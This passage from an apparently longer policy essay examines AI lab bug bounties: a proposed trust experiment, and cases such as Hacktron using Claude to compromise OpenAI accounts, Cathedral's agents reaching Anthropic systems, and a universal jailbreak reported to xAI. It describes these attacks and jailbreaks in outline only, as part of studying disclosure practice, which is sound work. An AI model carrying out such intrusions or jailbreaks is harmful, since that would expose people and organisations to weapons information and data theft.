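The most important comparison is between C and D. Both groups read about the same amount of testing with the same result, so any difference in trust must come from the use of a bounty. Comparing D only with A would mix up the effect of the bounty with the effect of hearing that anyone had tested the model. B matters because labs often announce a bounty and never report the results. If B's participants trusted the lab as much as D's, the lab would gain no extra trust by publishing good results.

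Comparing D with E would show whether people's trust holds after the terms are described to them. Labs could use F to estimate how much public trust they would lose by publishing real jailbreaks. That potential loss is what makes publication a useful signal of care. Researchers could use G to see whether people value a bounty more like an outside audit or more like a company's own tests.

Researchers could measure trust with questions from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey that asked how far people trusted AI companies, whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. The survey averaged the answers into one score. It would also be worth asking whether the law should require independent audits. If participants in D were less likely than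 those in C to support this requirement, that would be the first direct evidence that bounties make people less interested in other checks.

The groups would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

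people. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small, would take about 390 people in each group, or around 2,700 altogether. That is slightly fewer than took part in the experiment on AI audits. For a difference of 0.1, each group would need about 1,570 people and the whole study about 11,000. Testing all the comparisons at once would take more people still, because some would otherwise look significant by chance.

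Higher trust wouldn't necessarily be a good result, since the lab might not deserve it. To test whether trust depends on the evidence, researchers could tell some of D's participants that the testing had lasted ten hours instead of 1,000, which should impress a sensible reader much less. If both versions raised trust equally, people would be responding to the idea of a bounty rather than to the evidence it produced.

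A second survey a week later could imitate what happened to Fable 5. All participants would read that another company had found a narrow way round the model's safeguards, then answer the same questions again. Those who had read about the unclaimed bounty might lose less trust than those who hadn't, because they had some reason to think the safeguards were generally strong. Or they might feel misled and lose more. If explaining the bounty's limits in advance helps, trust should fall less in E, where participants had read that the bounty didn't count narrow jailbreaks, than in D.

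The general public may be the wrong audience to study, since hardly anyone reads launch announcements. The people whose trust matters most to a lab are officials, journalists, security specialists and the staff who choose software for large organisations. Researchers couldn't recruit 11,000 of them, but they could learn more from each person by using a conjoint design, in which participants compare pairs of labs with different features. If 300 specialists each compared ten pairs, they would produce 3,000 comparisons, though several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. The labs could differ in whether they had a bounty, who graded it, whether participants could publish, and how quickly repairs followed.

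Labs could also test this with real customers. When businesses ask about a model's security, a lab could include its bounty results in the documents it sends to only a randomly chosen half of them. It could then compare how many businesses in each half signed a contract and how many asked for an independent audit first.

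## Whether companies answer to the people who find flaws

A lab could win customers' trust with a bounty and still treat participants badly. Its accountability to them depends on whether, after reporting a flaw, they can get a reply, a fix, fair payment, and a hearing if the lab disagrees with them. The hearing matters most, because without one the lab could provide the other three only when it chose to, which would not make it accountable.

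The most detailed accounts concern conventional security holes rather than safety flaws, partly because NDAs prevent participants in the biological bounties from speaking publicly. These accounts are useful evidence of how labs treat outsiders, but a company that quickly repairs its login system may still be slow to address a jailbreak.

### Hacktron and OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, broke into the forum where OpenAI's users discuss its products. A second flaw, in OpenAI's own sign-in system, then let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including OpenAI employees. Through one employee's account they reached OpenAI's internal code, where they proposed a harmless change to prove their access. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that they avoided looking at sensitive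 information.

*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) gives the researchers' timeline. They reported the problem through OpenAI's security bounty that morning and later messaged friends at the company to make sure somebody saw it. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. It paid them $6,500 on 1 September, and they published their account 12 days later. They thanked OpenAI for resolving the issue quickly.

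The payment is harder to judge. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the team had spent nearly $3,000 on AI models, which left a little over $3,500 for three people's work. OpenAI told them that its rules excluded testing the forum, which is hosted by another company, Discourse, and that the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side. The rule is sensible, since OpenAI can't invite people to break into someone else's servers. But without the first break-in, the researchers would have found it much harder to show how much damage the sign-in flaw could do.

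Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, the usual reward for a vulnerability was $200 to $6,500. If that range still applied, Hacktron received the maximum for an ordinary finding, though OpenAI could pay far more for an exceptional one.

In early November, OpenAI raised its security rewards. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, and a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000. The $100,000 ceiling for exceptional findings did not change, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also promised to top up awards made in the previous 30 days, which excluded Hacktron's two-month-old award.

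OpenAI also announced on 6 November that Hacktron would help test the connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Work like this may be worth much more to a security firm than a bounty, but it is less useful to a student or a biologist who finds a flaw and has nothing to sell. A firm that hopes for such work has a reason not to complain about its reward.

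### A flaw outside the scope

OpenAI responded very differently to the Zero Day Initiative (2026), which buys software flaws from researchers and reports them to the companies responsible. In February, the initiative reported a security hole in Codex. OpenAI acknowledged the report the next day but took until 6 April to confirm that it could reproduce the problem. A week later, it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bounty.

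The Zero Day Initiative replied that it didn't accept bounties and asked when OpenAI would fix the flaw. OpenAI answered that the flaw wasn't in the default version of Codex. Four days later, the Zero Day Initiative gave notice that it would publish the flaw as a "0-day", meaning one with no fix. The only protection it could suggest was for users to restrict their use of the product.

OpenAI may have been right that few users were at risk. But a bounty's scope is supposed to determine who gets paid, and OpenAI gave the scope as a reason for rejecting a report from someone who didn't want to be paid. When the discussion failed, the Zero Day Initiative could at least warn the public, which someone who had signed the NDA for OpenAI's bio bounty couldn't have done.

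### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral is a start-up that sells AI security tools to businesses and the US government. In October 2026, it ran AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's security bounty. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in that time.

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*, gives both companies' accounts. Cathedral's agents got in through commercial software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that the agents had not reached customers' conversations with its models,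 the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

Anthropic dealt with the intrusion about as quickly as OpenAI had dealt with Hacktron's. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

In a draft report, Cathedral presented its findings as a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral maintained that it had accessed as little data as possible.

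Both had something to gain, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic wants customers to believe their data is safe. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but said many companies struggle with this risk.

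This was the closest any of these cases came to an independent hearing, and it happened because a newspaper asked for it. Most finders can't interest a national newspaper in their dispute. Stamos's reported comments also don't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules, and checking that would require Anthropic's logs.

Although Cathedral had been accused of breaking the rules, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, announced on 2 November that Cathedral's researchers would work with its teams to test its defences.

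### A jailbreak reported to xAI

The best first-hand account of someone reporting a safety flaw comes from Rich Barton-Cooper. The bounty at xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excludes problems with its models and tells people to email them to a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that he received only an automatic reply.

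Barton-Cooper wants an independent clearing house for jailbreaks, so the story helps his case. xAI may have read the report and fixed the flaw without telling him, but if so, he could not have known whether to keep warning people about it.

Being well known helps researchers only up to a point. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many frontier labs before release and has personal contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper say that labs listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

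| Finder and company | Kind of flaw | Reply | Fix | Payment | If they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron and OpenAI | Security | Same day | About 14 hours | $6,500 | OpenAI decided what the award covered |
| Zero Day Initiative and OpenAI | Security | Next day | No date given | Not wanted | The finder published |
| Cathedral and Anthropic | Security | Same day | Access cut the same day | None reported | They argued through the press |
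| Barton-Cooper and xAI | Safety | Automatic only | Unknown | None reported | Nobody to argue with |

The only safety case here is also the only one involving xAI, so we can't tell whether companies take safety flaws less seriously than security holes or xAI is slow to answer reports of both. Labs can also move quickly on safety flaws, as Anthropic did when it took under three weeks to train a classifier to block Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. But Anthropic had an unusually strong incentive because the government had forced its best model off the market, and a researcher working alone can't usually bring that kind of pressure.

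Finders with contacts, publicity or political influence seem to do better, and a bounty provides none of these. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they had to contact people they knew at the labs to get attention for their findings. Hacktron also messaged friends, even though it had a working channel and proof that it could reach OpenAI's code.

### What safety flaws have earned

Anthropic has made the largest known payments for safety flaws, $95,000 in its first private bounty and $55,000 in its public challenge. Participants earned an average of about $20 an hour in the first and $15 in the second, based on estimates of the time everyone spent, but hardly anyone earned the average. In the public challenge, four teams shared all the money and more than 300 other participants got nothing.

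OpenAI's public safety programme seems to have paid much less. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted six rewards by mid-2026. Together they came to between $1,500 and $37,750, since at least one was for the $250 minimum and none could exceed $7,500. Google paid out $17 million across all its bounties in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, though those programmes are older and larger in nearly every way.

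It isn't clear how long OpenAI took to make the six payments. According to the forum post, the programme began in July 2025, but OpenAI announced it publicly in March 2026. Six payments in a few months would be a slow start, whereas six in a year would suggest that the programme had a problem or that there were very few flaws to find.

The small number of rewards could have explanations other than robust systems, low awareness and stingy judging. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a report of a serious way to hijack an agent might be counted in the security programme's figures instead of the safety programme's. Duplicate reports may also explain some of the shortfall. The Hacker News commenter tptacek points out that bounty hunters very often report something that another researcher or the company's own staff have already found. The finder then gets nothing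 and usually can't check the company's claim that the flaw was already known.

The same commenter doubts that big companies try to cheat researchers. The people who run a large bounty want to show that it turns up interesting bugs, and the simplest measure of that is the amount paid out. That incentive is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's staff reject valid reports to save a few thousand dollars. It is a weaker reason to trust the programme's scope, which other people in the company may have set with other aims.

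### What happened when Google paid more

If low rewards are the problem, raising them should lead people to report more flaws. Google's bounty programme for security holes provides some evidence. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most important products, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards had barely changed since 2013, and Google left those for its least important products unchanged. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it.

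For each kind of flaw, they calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in the number found divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling the average reward doubled the number of flaws found.

| | Found per month before | Found per month after | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | About 37 | About 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
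| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 (0.7 to 9.0) |
| Flaws in Tier 0 products | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 (2.2 to 32.4) |

Paying more had a small effect on the total number of findings but apparently a very large effect on the number of the most valuable ones. Google's average payment for a Tier 0 flaw rose from about $7,400 to $16,600. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in Tier 0 findings, each additional one cost Google about $17,600 in rewards, which is cheap for a flaw that could affect users worldwide.

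The number of newcomers didn't rise much, but a few of them were very productive.

The Tier 0 result rests on few flaws, about six before the increase and 20 after it. Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products that October, which may have drawn attention to the same flaws. But in the Google programmes that kept their old reward tables, Wang and colleagues found no significant change in the number of flaws, so a general rise in bug hunting probably doesn't explain the result.

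Higher rewards may not affect reports of safety flaws in the same way. If OpenAI's safety programme had Google's overall elasticity, doubling the average payment would have raised the number of rewards from six to about seven. The Tier 0 figures are more encouraging, because they suggest that a lab should raise its top rewards for the most serious flaws rather than pay a little more for everything. OpenAI did something like this for security holes in November and could try the same with safety flaws, but a higher reward won't bring in reports of jailbreaks that the rules exclude.

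### The risks of reporting a flaw

Looking for jailbreaks means asking a model for things that the lab's usage policy forbids. Anyone who reports a jailbreak is therefore admitting that they breached the policy, and the company could respond by closing their account. This may not worry a professional tester with a contract, but an independent researcher could lose access to a tool they use every day.

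Safe harbour promises are meant to deal with this problem, but they generally protect people who follow a programme's rules, and most labs' security programmes exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the protection may therefore not clearly apply to people who find jailbreaks. Someone who emails a jailbreak to a safety address would need a lawyer to find out whether they are protected.

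The security cases show the same weakness. Hacktron broke into a forum that OpenAI's rules excluded, and Anthropic says Cathedral broke its rules too. Neither could safely assume that safe harbour covered everything it did. OpenAI's promise also couldn't bind prosecutors or Discourse, whose server Hacktron had entered. The matter ended well, as Discourse responded within a day and had a fix ready a day later, but Hacktron was relying on the goodwill of both companies.

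A lab could fairly easily extend safe harbour to anyone who finds a safety flaw in good faith, whether or not it pays for that kind of flaw. Because a person caught asking for help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher, the lab could limit this protection to people who report what they find promptly, stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, and share the dangerous answers with nobody else. These conditions would exclude someone who started calling it research only after being caught.

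Even a finder with full legal protection has nowhere to appeal a company's decision. OpenAI's 2024 security rules let the company change a flaw's priority and reward at its "sole discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals, which would help, but only in programmes that accept the report.

When researchers feel cheated, they may stop cooperating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and conclude that companies shouldn't make legal threats or break promises made in good faith. They also report Anthropic's warning that without a legitimate and well-paid way to report a jailbreak, someone malicious who found one might sell it on the black market.

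### The fear of creating evidence

A lab may also have a legal reason not to answer. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. A detailed jailbreak report, followed by an engineer's email agreeing that it's serious, would help prove that the company knew about the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They conclude that a lab has a perverse incentive to leave reports unacknowledged.

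There is some evidence that labs worry about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and OpenAI retreated after a public backlash. This shows that OpenAI wanted less exposure to lawsuits, but not that OpenAI, xAI or anyone else has ever ignored a jailbreak report because lawyers advised it. An unanswered email could have a more ordinary explanation, such as an understaffed safety team.

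Ignoring reports would also be a poor legal strategy. The finder keeps a copy of what they sent, and an automatic reply proves it arrived. If a reported jailbreak later helped someone hurt people, a jury might think worse of a company that never opened the warning than of one that read it and tried to fix the problem. The incentive to ignore warnings is probably stronger for internal documents, which outsiders may never learn about.

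Company lawyers might reasonably prefer that staff say as little as possible when replying to someone who reports a flaw. That person could then get a polite acknowledgement and a quick repair but no admission that the flaw was serious, which would make it hard to argue for a larger reward. Legislators could reduce the problem by barring plaintiffs from using a quick, documented response to a safety report as proof of negligence. Such a rule would be hard to write without also protecting companies that acknowledge every report but fix nothing.

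### The cost of reading reports

Companies have a fair complaint too, because most of the reports they receive are useless to them. In Google's programme, most reports don't reveal a bug, and the vast majority of new participants never find one. In the early months of OpenAI's security bounty, more than 4,500 researchers had signed up and the company had accepted about 50 vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*.

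A company whose rewards seem low may be spending most of its programme's money on checking reports, including the invalid ones. To use invented numbers, suppose that a company gets 1,000 reports a month, that 20 are valid, and that each takes half an hour to check at a cost of $100 an hour. Checking them costs $50,000 a month, or $2,500 for each valid report, which is ten times the $250 that OpenAI was recently paying for a safety flaw.

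AI models make this worse, because anyone can now use one to produce a long, confident and technically plausible report of a flaw that doesn't exist. If machine-written reports doubled the total in the example without adding any valid ones, each valid report would cost $5,000 to find. The real figure might be higher, since a plausible fake takes longer to reject than an obvious one. Labs don't publish how many of their safety reports are machine-written, so outsiders can't tell how much these reports slow replies. SecurityWeek reports that Google has temporarily stopped accepting reports about its products through its open-source bounty, but gives no reason.

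A company can't solve the problem by rejecting every report that AI helped to write, since such a ban would have kept out one of the most serious reports OpenAI is known to have received. For that report, Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to find the flaw in the forum's software and build a working attack. In Bradbury's account, one version of the model couldn't produce a reliable attack, but its successor did so overnight.

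Rewarding proof makes more sense. Under its November rules, OpenAI pays a bonus for high-quality reports, and it says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug. Its new loyalty scheme pays more to people with a good record. These incentives should discourage people from sending in hundreds of machine-written guesses, but they also favour established security researchers over a biologist who has found one important flaw and may never find another.

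Jailbreaks ought to be easier to check than many software flaws. The company can run the submitted prompt several times to see what the model does, and the forum post suggests using AI to grade the attempts. Anthropic's public challenge worked this way. Automatic grading suits a fixed list of questions better than an unexpected report about chemical weapons. The company may need a chemist to judge whether the model's answer would work, but it could use automatic checks to decide which reports the chemist should read first.

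### Google's case for excluding jailbreaks

Google doesn't think a bounty or disclosure programme is the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI excluded model safety from its security bounty for much the same reason.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 supports their view, but the repair also blocked more harmless requests. UK government testers kept finding new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 as OpenAI blocked the earlier ones. A lab can often stop a particular jailbreak quickly without removing the weakness that made it possible.

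Google's argument is therefore a good reason not to promise a permanent fix by a fixed date. It's also a reason to be careful about paying for every jailbreak, because a company could keep paying for slight variations on the same weakness for years. Labs can limit that cost by paying only for new methods that extract something dangerous, as Anthropic does.

The need for long-term research doesn't justify leaving a finder without an answer. Researchers need examples of what goes wrong, and a detailed report of a new jailbreak method is more useful to them than a complaint about one response. Yet when Barton-Cooper and Gleave used Google's feedback buttons, they got no acknowledgement and no way to find out whether anyone had acted. On its form for reporting illegal content, Google warns that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". A company that expects a repair to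 take a year could still tell the finder within a week that it has reproduced the jailbreak, and whether it thinks the answers are dangerous.
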